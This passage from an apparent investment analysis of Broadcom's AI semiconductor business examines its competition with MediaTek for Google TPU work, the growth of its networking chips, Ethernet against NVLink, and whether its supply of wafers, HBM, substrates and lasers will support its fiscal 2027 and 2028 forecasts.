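MediaTek also has the resources to narrow Broadcom's technical lead. It spent about $1.3 billion on research and development in the third quarter, slightly more than the $1.2 billion Broadcom's semiconductor segment spent on running costs in its latest quarter, although MediaTek's budget also covers phone and car chips. TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026) lists faster SerDes, "3.5D" packaging and optical links among the projects. Broadcom remains ahead in SerDes and packaging. It announced its 3.5D packaging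 in 2024, and by September 2026 it had taped out a switch with SerDes about as fast as those MediaTek is developing.

Google's parent, Alphabet, seems keen for this to work. Both Alphabet and Nvidia took part in MediaTek's $3.9 billion sale of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. The money will help MediaTek secure manufacturing capacity and components.

### Did Broadcom win the race between the TPU 8i and 8t?

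Tan's strongest evidence that AI companies need Broadcom came on the September call, when he said Broadcom was already shipping the TPU 8i, while MediaTek had yet to ship the 8t, "which, in fact, was initiated earlier". The shipping dates support him, as Broadcom began production shipments in the quarter to August 2 and MediaTek first shipped in September.

The start dates are less certain. Tan gave none, and he was describing a competitor's project. The comparison did not come from Google, which would know when each project began.

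Even if Tan is right about the dates, the two projects differed in several ways. The 8t is for training, while the 8i is for inference. MediaTek was making its first TPU, whereas Broadcom had about ten years of experience. Google had also taken on the 8t's compute die, so some of the extra time could have been Google's. The comparison is reasonable evidence that an experienced full-service supplier is faster, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to MediaTek.

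The 8t met or came close to its main public targets. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that MediaTek's first TPU, then apparently called v7e, would enter risk production by the end of March 2026. Risk production is a small early run made before the factory is confident of the process. Counterpoint expected full production in late 2026, which is what happened. MediaTek's revenue for 2026 should be at least two and a half times what it forecast a year earlier.

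A delay of a few months can still be expensive. If Google had 500 megawatts of data center ready and the chip was late, it would earn nothing from those buildings until the chip arrived. Tan told analysts that Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, without having to resubmit designs. That record may be worth more to a customer in a hurry than the markup on memory.

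MediaTek's next TPU will be a harder test. The company plans high-volume production in the first quarter of 2028, but TrendForce reported in April that the target was the end of 2027. Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* that MediaTek's executives responded to rumors of a delay and poor packaging yields by saying the project was on track. EconoTimes cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the first tape-out will be in January 2027, which would leave about a year to find and fix any faults.

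The packaging rumors concern EMIB, an Intel method that connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Counterpoint considered a version of it a major risk for this chip because Intel still had to raise yields and the substrate makers had to be ready. So Tan's point about yields may apply better to MediaTek's second TPU than to its first.

### Will Broadcom keep its share?

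Tan conceded in June that Google would diversify its suppliers. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his March argument, because Google knows Broadcom's work better than any other customer does and has decided it doesn't need Broadcom for every TPU. Tan now makes a narrower argument, that Google has promised Broadcom a very large sum regardless of what it buys elsewhere.

Broadcom may already have lost a substantial part of its share at Google. If Google pays MediaTek $16 billion in 2027 and Broadcom $20 billion, the least that Tan's forecast implies, MediaTek gets 44 percent of the total. If Google pays Broadcom $40 billion instead, MediaTek gets 29 percent. MediaTek's share of the chips is probably higher than either figure, because Google's payments to Broadcom include the 8i's memory, while Google buys the 8t's memory itself.

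Across all customers, Broadcom's lead is much larger. If XPUs are about 70 percent of its AI revenue, as Tan's comments in June suggest, Broadcom expects to sell about $80 billion of them in fiscal 2027. That is as much as the entire custom accelerator market MediaTek assumed for 2027 when it set its 20 percent target. If MediaTek sells the $16 billion that target implies, its share would be at most 17 percent, and lower once Amazon's and Microsoft's chips are counted.

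Anthropic affects this comparison most, because the 5 gigawatts Tan expects it to take in 2027 will use Broadcom's 8i. Morningstar had expected Google to add a second supplier and still thinks Broadcom will keep the "lion's share" of TPU volume for at least five years. That looks likely for 2027 if Anthropic's plans hold. It would be less likely if Anthropic began using the 8t for part of its training, which it could do through Google Cloud without changing Broadcom's agreement with Google.

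MediaTek poses little threat to Broadcom's fiscal 2027 forecast. Its entire 2027 program is about as large as the $15 billion by which Broadcom's $115 billion outlook exceeds $100 billion. When Broadcom set that outlook in September, it knew about the 8t, and MediaTek had already told investors to expect $12 billion to $16 billion. The only change since then is MediaTek's rise to the top of that range. Tan says customers want more chips than Broadcom can supply. They also have a reason to stay because Broadcom has secured components that they would otherwise have to find themselves.

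Broadcom's $230 billion outlook for fiscal 2028 is more exposed to competition than its 2027 forecast. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship nearly 5 million TPUs in 2028 and to account for 26 percent of all custom AI accelerators, second to Broadcom. Counterpoint's forecast depends on enough packaging capacity and excludes any work MediaTek might win from Meta. MediaTek has also signed a second, unnamed accelerator customer and expects the first revenue from it in 2028. Counterpoint says Google is also giving Marvell more custom chip work.

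Competition for the TPUs after that has already begun. Broadcom is working on later generations, but TrendForce reports that Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, considers MediaTek's Icefish project the only officially confirmed version of the tenth-generation TPU. Google may simply not have confirmed Broadcom's version yet. If Google ordered only MediaTek's, Broadcom would still have its commitment in dollars, but it would have no part in a generation of the chip that brought it into the AI business.

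## How much of the growth comes from networking chips?

Networking chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in Broadcom's AI revenue over the year to August 2, 2026, and XPUs for the rest. Some networking customers use GPUs instead of XPUs, so networking revenue depends less than XPU revenue on whether six customers stay with Broadcom.

### Why accelerators need fast links

When thousands of accelerators train one model, each group of chips usually works on different text. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups have to average their results before the next step. For Llama 3 70B, a full set of changes takes up about as much space as the weights, or 140 gigabytes. A link of 200 gigabits a second carries 25 gigabytes a second, so sending the set once takes 5.6 seconds. An 800-gigabit link takes 1.4 seconds. Engineers spread the data over many links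 and keep the chips calculating while it travels, but accelerators still sit idle when the data arrives late.

Answering questions moves less data but is more sensitive to delay. Suppose 64 Ironwood chips share Llama 3 70B. They can read all the weights in 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 19 milliseconds for a single chip. But they have to combine partial results about twice in each of the model's 80 layers, or about 160 times per token. If each exchange takes 2 microseconds, the exchanges add another 0.3 milliseconds and the chips run at half the speed. If each exchange takes 0.4 microseconds, they add 0.06 milliseconds.

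Clusters therefore keep the frequent, urgent exchanges on the scale-up network and leave traffic that can wait a little longer to the scale-out network.

### The path from one chip to another

Data leaves an accelerator through its SerDes. If the destination is in the same rack, the signal usually travels over copper to a switch. The switch reads the address on each packet (a small block of data) and sends it out through another SerDes toward the right accelerator.

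Fast electrical signals fade within a few meters of copper, so links between racks usually use glass fiber. An optical module plugged into the switch converts the electrical signal to light. Inside the module, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the signal, a laser provides the light, and a photodiode turns incoming light back into electricity. A second module does the same at the far end.

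Broadcom sells chips for nearly every step:

| Product | Job | Capacity | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 6 | Switch for scale-up and scale-out | 102.4 terabits a second | Volume production, March 2026 |
| Tomahawk 7 | Its successor | 204.8 terabits a second | Taped out by September 2026 |
| Tomahawk Ultra | Low-delay switch for scale-up | 51.2 terabits a second | First deployments, autumn 2026 |
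| Jericho4 | Router linking data centers | 3.2 terabits a second per port | Samples, August 2025 |
| Taurus | DSP for optical modules | 1.6 terabits a second | Samples, March 2026 |

Jericho4 is for companies that can't get enough power for a whole cluster at one site. Broadcom (2025) says it can connect more than a million XPUs in several data centers, over more than 100 kilometers. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through fiber. If the far end signals that it is overloaded, a 3.2-terabit port there can still receive about 400 megabytes before the sender's reaction takes effect, so the router needs a lot of memory to hold the excess. Jericho4 also encrypts the traffic, since it leaves the building.

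Taurus takes in eight electrical lanes and sends out four optical lanes at 400 gigabits a second each, according to Broadcom's March 2026 announcement. Halving the number of optical lanes means fewer lasers per module. Broadcom also makes several kinds of laser, including electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs) and continuous-wave lasers. An EML combines the light source and the part that switches the light on and off on one chip, while a continuous-wave laser shines steadily and a separate component adds the data.

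Broadcom can announce that it is shipping one of these products a year or more before the product brings in substantial revenue. It announced in June 2025 that it "ships" Tomahawk 6, but the trade site Gazettabyte described the chips as samples, and volume production came nine months later. Broadcom announced Tomahawk Ultra the same way in July 2025. According to Stock Alarm, Kawwas said in September 2026 that customers were starting to deploy it that quarter.

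### How SerDes speed sets a switch's capacity

A switch's capacity is its number of SerDes lanes multiplied by the speed of each lane. Tomahawk 4 had 512 lanes of 50 gigabits a second, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom ships its 25.6 Tbps Tomahawk 4*, and each later generation has doubled the lane speed.

| Switch | Lanes | Speed per lane | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 4 | 512 | 50 gigabits a second | 25.6 terabits a second |
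| Tomahawk 5 | 512 | 100 gigabits a second | 51.2 terabits a second |
| Tomahawk 6 | 512 | 200 gigabits a second | 102.4 terabits a second |
| Tomahawk 6, second version | 1,024 | 100 gigabits a second | 102.4 terabits a second |
| Tomahawk 7 | 512 (implied) | 400 gigabits a second | 204.8 terabits a second |

More capacity lets a switch have more ports at a given speed, which makes large networks simpler. In a two-tier network, accelerators connect to "leaf" switches, and each leaf connects to every "spine" switch. If all the links run at 200 gigabits a second, a Tomahawk 6 has 512 ports. A leaf can use 256 of them for accelerators and 256 for spines, and each spine can connect to 512 leaves, so the network can connect 512 × 256, or 131,072, accelerators. Broadcom (2026) quotes Bob Wheeler of the research firm LightCounting giving the same figure, as "128K".

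Tomahawk 5 has half as many ports at that speed, so two tiers would connect only 32,768 accelerators. A larger cluster would need a third tier, which adds delay and requires more optical modules.

The larger network uses 768 switch chips, but it gives each accelerator only 200 gigabits a second, which is slow for a modern one. If each accelerator needed 800 gigabits a second, the speed of Broadcom's newest network adapter, the operator could build four copies of the network side by side. That would take 3,072 switch chips, or one for every 43 accelerators, not counting those in the scale-up network.

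SerDes are also the hard part for competitors. Marvell is developing a switch that handles about 100 terabits a second and considers faster SerDes and better packaging the main hurdles (Liu, 2026, *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development*).

### Ethernet against NVLink and InfiniBand

Nvidia connects the GPUs in its racks with NVLink, its own scale-up technology. For scale-out it sells InfiniBand, which came from supercomputing, and also Ethernet.

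The case against Ethernet is that it was designed for ordinary data traffic. When a traditional Ethernet switch runs out of buffer space, it drops packets, and the sender has to resend them. One late packet can hold up every accelerator waiting for the result. Ethernet packets also have fairly long headers, which waste capacity when messages are short. NVLink has the further advantage that Nvidia designs both the link and the GPUs it connects.

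Tomahawk Ultra addresses these problems by letting a sender transmit only when the receiver has signaled that it has space, and by having the hardware at each link resend damaged packets. Broadcom (2025) puts the delay through the switch at 250 nanoseconds and the total delay between two XPUs at under 400. The switch also cuts the header from 46 bytes to as few as 10. For a 64-byte message, a 10-byte header raises the message's share of the packet from 58 to 86 percent.

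The switch can also do some of the arithmetic by adding up the accelerators' results and sending back the total, so the accelerators don't have to send their results to each other. Nvidia's switches already had this feature, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk Ultra Launch for Scale-up Ethernet*, so Broadcom was catching up here.

Ethernet's main advantage is that many companies make compatible equipment, so a customer can change its switch supplier without changing its accelerators. Using Ethernet for both networks also lets the customer manage them with the same tools, and Broadcom says it makes regrouping XPUs for different jobs easier.

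Ethernet is already strong in scale-out, and Nvidia's decision to sell Ethernet switches is good evidence of that. Its position in scale-up is less settled. Tan told analysts in September that Tomahawk Ultra would perform as well as anything before it, but Broadcom's launch announcement includes no measurements comparing it with NVLink. OpenAI's choice of Tomahawk 6 for Jalapeño's scale-up network is better evidence for Ethernet, because OpenAI has to make the system work. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) reports that in October the switch maker Arista was still recruiting partners, including AMD, Meta and Microsoft, to make Ethernet scale-up designs practical.

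Broadcom doesn't need to displace NVLink to meet its 2027 forecast. It can sell Ethernet networking for its customers' XPUs while Nvidia keeps using NVLink inside its own racks. It would need to win over companies that use Nvidia's GPUs only if it wanted to sell them scale-up switches too.

### Copper against co-packaged optics

Copper cables need no laser and, over short distances, no signal processor. On the March call, Tan said Broadcom's SerDes let customers keep using copper for scale-up as their clusters grow, and that optical links cost more and use significantly more power. He expected XPU customers to stay with copper even when lane speeds reach 400 gigabits a second in 2028.

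Eight days later, Broadcom (2026) announced its products for an optical networking conference and wrote that AI networking needs "a paradigm shift from electrical to optical-based scale-up architectures". This seems to conflict with Tan's remarks. But the announcement gives no date for the shift, so both statements could be right if copper lasts through 2028 and optics replaces it later. The audiences also differed, with investors on the call and optical engineers at the conference.

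Distance explains part of the disagreement. Broadcom's longest active copper cables, which contain chips that boost the signal, reach 6 meters, enough to connect a rack to its neighbors. At 128 accelerators per rack, a Tomahawk 6 network of 512 accelerators would fill four racks, which copper could probably still connect. OpenAI's 2,048-chip version of Jalapeño fills 16 racks and needs optical links.

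Longer links use either separate optical modules or co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. In a conventional switch, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board to reach the module, and a digital signal processor (DSP) corrects the resulting distortion. Co-packaging shortens that path to millimeters, which Broadcom (2025) says reduces power use and delay and makes links less likely to drop out.

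The drawback is harder maintenance. A technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in minutes, but a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole switch. Customers also lose some freedom to buy optical parts from different companies, so Broadcom and others have started work on a common specification for those parts.

Broadcom can profit from any of these outcomes, though not equally. Equipping every port of a Tomahawk 6 takes 64 modules of 1.6 terabits, each with a DSP that Broadcom could supply. Copper would eliminate those DSP sales, while co-packaging could eliminate many of them but add sales of higher-value switches. LightCounting expects the industry to ship more than 100 million modules of 1.6 and 3.2 terabits over five years, so plug-in modules will not disappear soon. In June, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked when optical and co-packaged products would bring in meaningful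 revenue, but Tan answered only the other part of his question.

### Sales to companies that use GPUs

Since Ethernet isn't tied to one processor, the same switch can connect XPUs or GPUs. Kawwas said in September that nearly all the large AI companies building XPUs with Broadcom use Tomahawk 6, and that companies without Broadcom XPUs use it too. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, endorsed both Tomahawk 6 and Tomahawk Ultra when Broadcom launched them.

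Broadcom can therefore still earn revenue from networking chips when a customer chooses GPUs over an XPU, though it would lose most of the sale.

Broadcom does not disclose how its networking revenue splits between XPU and GPU data centers. Tan said in June that the company was shipping "a lot of networking to non-XPU", which helped push networking to an unusually high share of AI revenue that quarter.

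### Networking's share of AI revenue

The dollar figures for networking and XPUs below come from multiplying Broadcom's AI revenue by the shares Tan gave on each call.

| Quarter | AI revenue | Networking's share | Networking | XPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To February 1, 2026 | $8.4 billion | One-third | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| To May 3, 2026 | $10.8 billion | Almost 40% | $4.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
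| To August 2, 2026 | $16.7 billion | 27% | $4.5 billion | $12.2 billion |

In the second quarter, networking contributed about $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion increase in AI revenue. In the third quarter, it contributed only about $0.2 billion of the $5.9 billion increase, because XPU revenue almost doubled as Broadcom delivered Ironwood chips to Google and Anthropic. If XPU revenue had stayed flat, networking's share of AI revenue would have risen to 41 percent.

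The third quarter's share was well below the 33 to 40 percent of AI revenue that Tan had said in March he expected from networking in any quarter. He had already lowered his estimate in June, when he said 40 percent was about the maximum and around 30 percent was more likely, according to MarketBeat. Networking revenue was still more than two and a half times what it had been a year earlier, so the lower share doesn't indicate weak demand. But it does make Broadcom more dependent on XPUs, which have lower profit margins than networking chips.

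Tan expected both networking and XPU revenue to triple from a year earlier in the quarter to November 1. If networking was about a third of AI revenue in the year-earlier quarter, tripling would bring it to about $6.5 billion, or 30 percent of the $21.7 billion in AI revenue Broadcom forecast. Networking revenue would then be up more than 40 percent from the previous quarter, when it grew about 5 percent. The December 9 results should show whether networking revenue tripled.

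### Is Broadcom gaining market share?

Tan told analysts in March that "we are clearly gaining share in networking", CRN reported. He gave no market-share figure, but cited as evidence that large data center operators were buying Tomahawk 6 whether they used XPUs or GPUs.

Broadcom's own numbers at the time gave only modest support to the claim that it was gaining share in AI networking. Its AI networking revenue had grown 60 percent in a year, compared with about 140 percent for its XPU revenue. Spending on AI networks was presumably rising fast too, so Broadcom may not have outgrown the market.

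The claim looks better after the third quarter, when Broadcom's networking revenue grew by more than 150 percent. Nvidia reported that its data center revenue grew 110 percent, to $107.6 billion, in its quarter to late October. The comparison favors Broadcom but is rough. Nvidia's figure combines GPUs with networking, so its networking revenue may have grown much faster or slower than the total, and the two quarters ended almost three months apart.

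The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that Broadcom reached the market first. Analysts at LightCounting and Dell'Oro Group praised Tomahawk 6 in Broadcom's March announcement, and Wheeler wrote that the company had been first "generation after generation" in data center switches. Neither quote includes a market share, and Broadcom chose which quotes to publish. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* called Broadcom the leader among companies that sell switch chips to others, but said it faced heavy competition from Cisco and Nvidia.

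Competitors have announced switch chips that match the Tomahawk 6's capacity. Nvidia had already announced a 102.4-terabit switch for production in 2026 when Broadcom shipped its first Tomahawk 6 samples. Cisco announced its G300, with the same capacity, in February 2026 and claimed that it shortens AI jobs by 28 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Marvell is promoting its Teralynx T100 on port count, low latency and capacity. Marvell is also Broadcom's main rival in optical DSPs, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*.

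In June, Tan said Broadcom was at least one generation ahead in networking. Tomahawk 7 would support this claim if it reaches customers well before any rival's 200-terabit switch, but it may arrive too late to matter much for fiscal 2027. Broadcom taped it out in mid-2026, and first samples typically take about six months. If it then takes nine months to reach volume production, as Tomahawk 6 did, it would get there between August and November 2027, around the end of the fiscal year.

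Most switch revenue in fiscal 2027 should therefore come from Tomahawk 6. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan said on the September call that he had heard the chip was almost sold out for the following year. Kawwas called it "a phenomenal success" but did not confirm that it was almost sold out. If Sur is right, Broadcom's supply, rather than demand, will limit Tomahawk 6 sales.

### What networking adds to the 2027 forecast

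Tan expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years. If networking makes up 27 to 31 percent of the $115 billion Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027, it will bring in $31 billion to $36 billion, up from about $18 billion in fiscal 2026.

Broadcom could pass $100 billion with much less networking revenue. If XPU revenue reaches about $80 billion, networking has to contribute only $20 billion, or $5 billion a quarter. It brought in about $4.5 billion in the quarter to August 2. If networking has a disappointing year, Broadcom would therefore beat its original forecast by much less, but it would probably miss $100 billion only if XPU revenue also fell short.

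## Has Broadcom secured enough supply?

Broadcom has probably secured most of the parts it needs for $100 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. By May 2026 it had signed binding purchase contracts worth $128.1 billion, nearly all due in fiscal 2027 and 2028. But it doesn't disclose which parts these contracts cover, and a shortage of one part can delay a whole chip.

### What Tan claimed

On the March call, Tan said Broadcom had "fully secured" capacity in leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates for 2026 through 2028. Broadcom had signed early contracts for substrates and for T-glass, a glass cloth used inside them. Its customers had shared their plans for the next two to four years, so it could order before most competitors knew what they would need. It was also investing in new capacity with suppliers.

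His later statements were not quite the same:

| Call | Supply for 2027 | Supply for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | "Fully secured" | "Fully secured" |
| June 2026 | Secured | "Working on 2028 and 2029 right now" |
| September 2026 | Secured for $115 billion of AI revenue | Secured for $230 billion of AI revenue |

The June answer, in MarketBeat's transcript, looks like a step back from March. The most likely reason is that customers had asked for more. Tan said on the same call that Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans were far ahead of what Broadcom had expected six months earlier. He gave no revenue figure for 2028 in March, so "fully secured" could only have meant enough for what Broadcom was planning then.

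By September, Tan had put the revenue figure at $230 billion. Some press accounts mention only "line of sight" to that figure, but in Stock Alarm's transcript Tan uses the phrase for the revenue and then adds that "we have secured the supply to meet this outlook."

Broadcom seems to be finding it harder to get more supply than it planned for. In June, Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether Broadcom could obtain extra wafers and HBM if a customer wanted them, and Tan replied, "By and large, yes." Three months later he said demand exceeded the $115 billion outlook and that Broadcom would "work to improve supply."

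### Reservations, prepayments and binding purchases

A chip company can secure supply in several ways. It can reserve capacity, which costs little, but the supplier may give that capacity to someone else if it gets a better offer. It can pay in advance, which helps the supplier build a production line and gives the buyer a strong reason not to withdraw. Or it can sign a binding contract to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price around an agreed date, in which case it has to pay even if its own customers cancel.

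Broadcom's filings disclose long-term binding purchases, and the total changed enormously in three months:

| Due in | As of February 1, 2026 | As of May 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2026 | $28 million | $22 million |
| Fiscal 2027 | $12 million | $55.2 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $10 million | $72.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $54 million | $128.1 billion |

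The table leaves out contracts with a year or less to run and any that Broadcom can cancel without penalty, so fiscal 2026 looks almost empty even though Broadcom was buying billions of dollars of parts.

Tan made his "fully secured" claim on March 4, between the two dates. Broadcom may have signed some of the contracts by then, but its filing for the quarter to February 1 lists only a dividend among events after the quarter ended. The claim therefore probably rested largely on reservations, or on agreements that Broadcom was still turning into contracts, though it was much better supported by May.

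Broadcom shows little sign of having made large prepayments. Its short-term prepaid expenses were only $1.1 billion on May 3, and part of the increase since November came from taxes. Payments for parts due more than a year later could appear elsewhere on the balance sheet.

### Is $128 billion enough?

The commitments are costs and the forecast is revenue, so comparing them requires an estimate of what the chips cost to make. In the quarter to August 2, production costs were about 33 percent of revenue in Broadcom's semiconductor segment. XPUs cost more than the average because of their memory, so the share for AI chips is probably higher. The table shows how much of the production cost the May commitments would cover if that cost were different shares of revenue.

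| Production cost as a share of revenue | Cost of $115 billion of sales | Covered by fiscal 2027 commitments | Cost of $230 billion of sales | Covered by fiscal 2028 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $38 billion | 145% | $76 billion | 96% |
| 40% | $46 billion | 120% | $92 billion | 79% |
| 50% | $58 billion | 96% | $115 billion | 63% |

By this measure, fiscal 2027 looks well covered, and fiscal 2028 is surprisingly close to covered given that it was still 18 months away. Broadcom could also have added contracts between May and September, when Tan raised his claim for 2028.

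But some of the $128.1 billion may not be for chips. Broadcom describes the purchases as "primarily inventory" without breaking them down. On June 8 it arranged for the investment firm Apollo to take over some of its agreements to buy complete AI racks. If the May total included those agreements, part of it was for power supplies, cooling and other companies' equipment. In the extreme case, subtracting all $35 billion that Apollo and its partners raised for the first gigawatt would leave about $93 billion for two years. That amount is 27 percent of the $345 billion Broadcom expects to sell, and would not be enough without shorter contracts.

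The same filing includes a warning that seems to conflict with commitments this large. It says Broadcom does not "generally" have long-term capacity commitments with its contract manufacturers, and that substantially all of their work is on purchase orders with no minimum quantities. It says much the same about suppliers of materials. The warning may be standard wording that Broadcom had not updated, or the big contracts may be with a few companies that count as exceptions. Either way, the commitments table shows what Broadcom must buy, but not what a supplier would owe if it delivered late.

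Broadcom also took a substantial risk to get this supply. Its supply commitments exceed the roughly $106 billion of total revenue it expects for fiscal 2026. If a large customer canceled, Broadcom might have to pay for memory and wafers it no longer needed, although it could use some of them in another customer's chips.

### Wafers and advanced packaging

Nearly all of Broadcom's outsourced wafers come from TSMC. Leading-edge wafers are scarce because the same production lines serve Nvidia, phone makers and Broadcom's competitors in custom chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Moving a finished design to another foundry would also be slow, because the designers would have to adapt it to a different process. When Arcuri asked whether Broadcom might use other foundries, Tan didn't answer that part of the question.

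Broadcom says its orders are "a meaningful portion" of TSMC's capacity, which should give it some influence. It also warns that TSMC could prioritize other customers or cut deliveries at short notice, and says TSMC has raised its prices. Most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan, so a conflict with China could stop deliveries regardless of any contracts.

TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins each processor to its memory on an interposer. Capacity is tight partly because AI packages keep growing. An interposer twice as large takes up about twice as much of a wafer, so the same production line makes roughly half as many. MediaTek's TPUs also compete for this capacity.

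In September, Tan said Broadcom had secured "leading-edge wafers, substrates, and HBM memory," but he didn't mention packaging separately. He may have been counting it with the wafers, since TSMC sells both. If he wasn't, the omission is important, because a finished die can't be used until it is packaged.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. Each HBM stack consists of thin memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections, and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 percent chance of being good, only about 89 percent of stacks will work. HBM also uses more silicon than ordinary memory of the same capacity, so the memory makers can't increase HBM production quickly without making less of their other products.

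Each Ironwood package needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a million packages need 8 million stacks. A 10 percent shortfall would hold up 100,000 packages even if every other part had arrived. Broadcom also needs the right generation of HBM, because processors designed for one generation generally can't use another.

A reservation protects Broadcom least when memory prices are rising, because a memory maker then has more to gain by selling to someone else. Broadcom warns that suppliers have at times limited deliveries, raised prices or favored other customers, and it names memory chips as one of the materials at risk. In the half-year to May 3, it bought more than three-quarters of its manufacturing materials from five suppliers, some of which were the only source of what they sold.

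### Substrates and T-glass

Large AI packages need large substrates, with many layers of wiring to carry power and signals to and from the circuit board. Each layer adds a chance of a defect, so a factory gets fewer good substrates from the same equipment. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main producers.

T-glass is a glass cloth used in the substrate's core. Ordinary circuit-board material expands more than silicon when heated, which can bend a large package and break its connections. T-glass expands less than ordinary glass cloth, so it keeps the package flat. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) makes most of the world's supply.

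T-glass cloth is a small part of a chip's cost, but without it the substrate makers can't produce enough of the largest substrates, and the processors and memory have to wait. An early contract for the cloth is valuable even if Broadcom never handles it, because Broadcom can direct it to the substrate companies that work on its chips. New suppliers could help eventually, but customers have to test a different cloth in a finished package before relying on it, and Broadcom says approving any new supplier typically takes a long time.

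### The Singapore factory

Broadcom is also building its own substrate capacity in Singapore with a partner that Tan did not name. In September he said the factory would start in fiscal 2027 and address "a key part of our supply bottlenecks." Kawwas said it would go into production "shortly."

Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use the factory, but Tan gave only the starting date. Customers usually need to test substrates from a new factory before they accept them, and yields tend to be low at first. Tan's answer is consistent with production starting in November 2026 or the following summer. With the earlier start, the Singapore factory could contribute to most of fiscal 2027, while with the later one it would help mainly in fiscal 2028.

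It is also unclear whether the $115 billion outlook already includes substrates from Singapore. If it does, some of the supply that Tan called secured in September was to come from a factory that had not yet opened. If it doesn't, the factory could help Broadcom sell more than that. Either way, Broadcom would still need T-glass and would need TSMC to package the chips.

### Lasers

Broadcom makes its own lasers, unlike the other parts, in factories in the United States and Singapore. Other producers include the American companies Lumentum and Coherent. Lasers for long optical links need indium phosphide, a material that emits light much better than silicon. Indium phosphide wafers are smaller and more fragile than silicon ones, so production is hard to expand.

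Tan said in September that demand for lasers was "far surpassing supply out there in the industry." Kawwas said Broadcom was more than tripling its laser capacity in a year and would increase it significantly in each of the next two years. Broadcom still has to buy the indium phosphide, which it lists among its critical materials, and it warns that trade tensions with China have sometimes affected its supplies.

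Broadcom could still ship XPUs during a laser shortage, but a customer might be unable to connect its racks and might then ask to delay its next batch.

Broadcom is spending more on equipment because of the factories. Capital spending was $231 million in the quarter to May 3. Broadcom (2026) put it at $0.5 billion for the following quarter, and the company expected $1.4 billion for the quarter to November 1. That is six times the amount two quarters earlier, but only 4 percent of expected revenue. Broadcom is adding capacity where it sees particular shortages and leaving the far more expensive wafer and memory factories to its suppliers.

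### What inventory shows

Broadcom's stock of parts and chips has grown, but its sales have recently grown faster.

| Date | Inventory | Days it would last |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2026 | $3.0 billion | 68 |
| May 3, 2026 | $4.3 billion | 86 |
| August 2, 2026 | $4.5 billion | About 60 |

Broadcom gave the first two figures for days of inventory on its June call. Dividing inventory by the semiconductor segment's production costs reproduces both, and the same method gives about 60 days for August.

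The increase in inventory before May was a good sign for the next quarter. Broadcom said it was preparing to ship more custom accelerators, and AI revenue then rose 54 percent to $16.7 billion, above its $16 billion forecast. By May, finished goods had nearly tripled since November to $1.9 billion, but raw materials were only $0.7 billion, so Broadcom was holding chips that were almost ready to ship and had no large reserve of memory or other materials for 2027.

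Inventory may have fallen to 60 days because Broadcom shipped what it had built up, or because it couldn't get parts fast enough to keep as many days' worth in stock. Its guidance for the quarter to November 1 implied about $9 billion of semiconductor production costs, so the August inventory would cover only half of that quarter. Sales in 2027 therefore depend almost entirely on what suppliers deliver from now on.

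### Land, power and finished buildings

Broadcom's customers also need land, a connection to enough electricity, and a "shell," the finished building before the computers go in. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked in September whether data center space and power were the largest constraint for fiscal 2027. Tan called the issue "more than a big concern" and said it determines when capacity can go into service, but he also listed silicon, substrates and memory, and said each could be the bottleneck at different times.

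Customers also have to buy ordinary memory for their AI servers. The companies that make HBM make this memory too, so expanding production of one can worsen the shortage of the other. CRN noted in its report on the call that the memory shortage could delay the deployment of Broadcom's chips, even though Broadcom doesn't supply the missing memory. A customer with enough XPUs, data center space and electricity could still have to wait for servers.

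The $115 billion should already allow for some delays, since Broadcom reviews each customer's sites before including that customer's orders. But Broadcom relies on its customers for much of the information, and it warns in its May filing that they may underestimate the data center space, power or water they need, or fail to obtain it.

Tan did not name any site that was running late, but some customers have little time. In early December 2026, OpenAI was still negotiating for the Texas building where it might put some of its 2027 chips. OpenAI may have enough space elsewhere, so these talks are not evidence of a delay. But a delivery date is less certain when the site has no signed lease than when it already has power. Meta's first gigawatt is due from the second half of 2027, which leaves even less room for delay within the fiscal year.

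Construction delays may help explain the low revenue per gigawatt in Tan's outlook, and they could cut revenue in fiscal 2027. The size of the cut would depend on how many sites are late at once. To reach $115 billion with steady growth from the $21.7 billion forecast for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, Broadcom would need about $34 billion in the final quarter of fiscal 2027, or $11 billion a month. If customers postponed all their deliveries by one month, revenue for the year would fall to about $104 billion. A two-month delay would bring it below $100 billion, though Broadcom would have the chips ready and could still sell them in fiscal 2028.

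## How profitable is the AI chip revenue?

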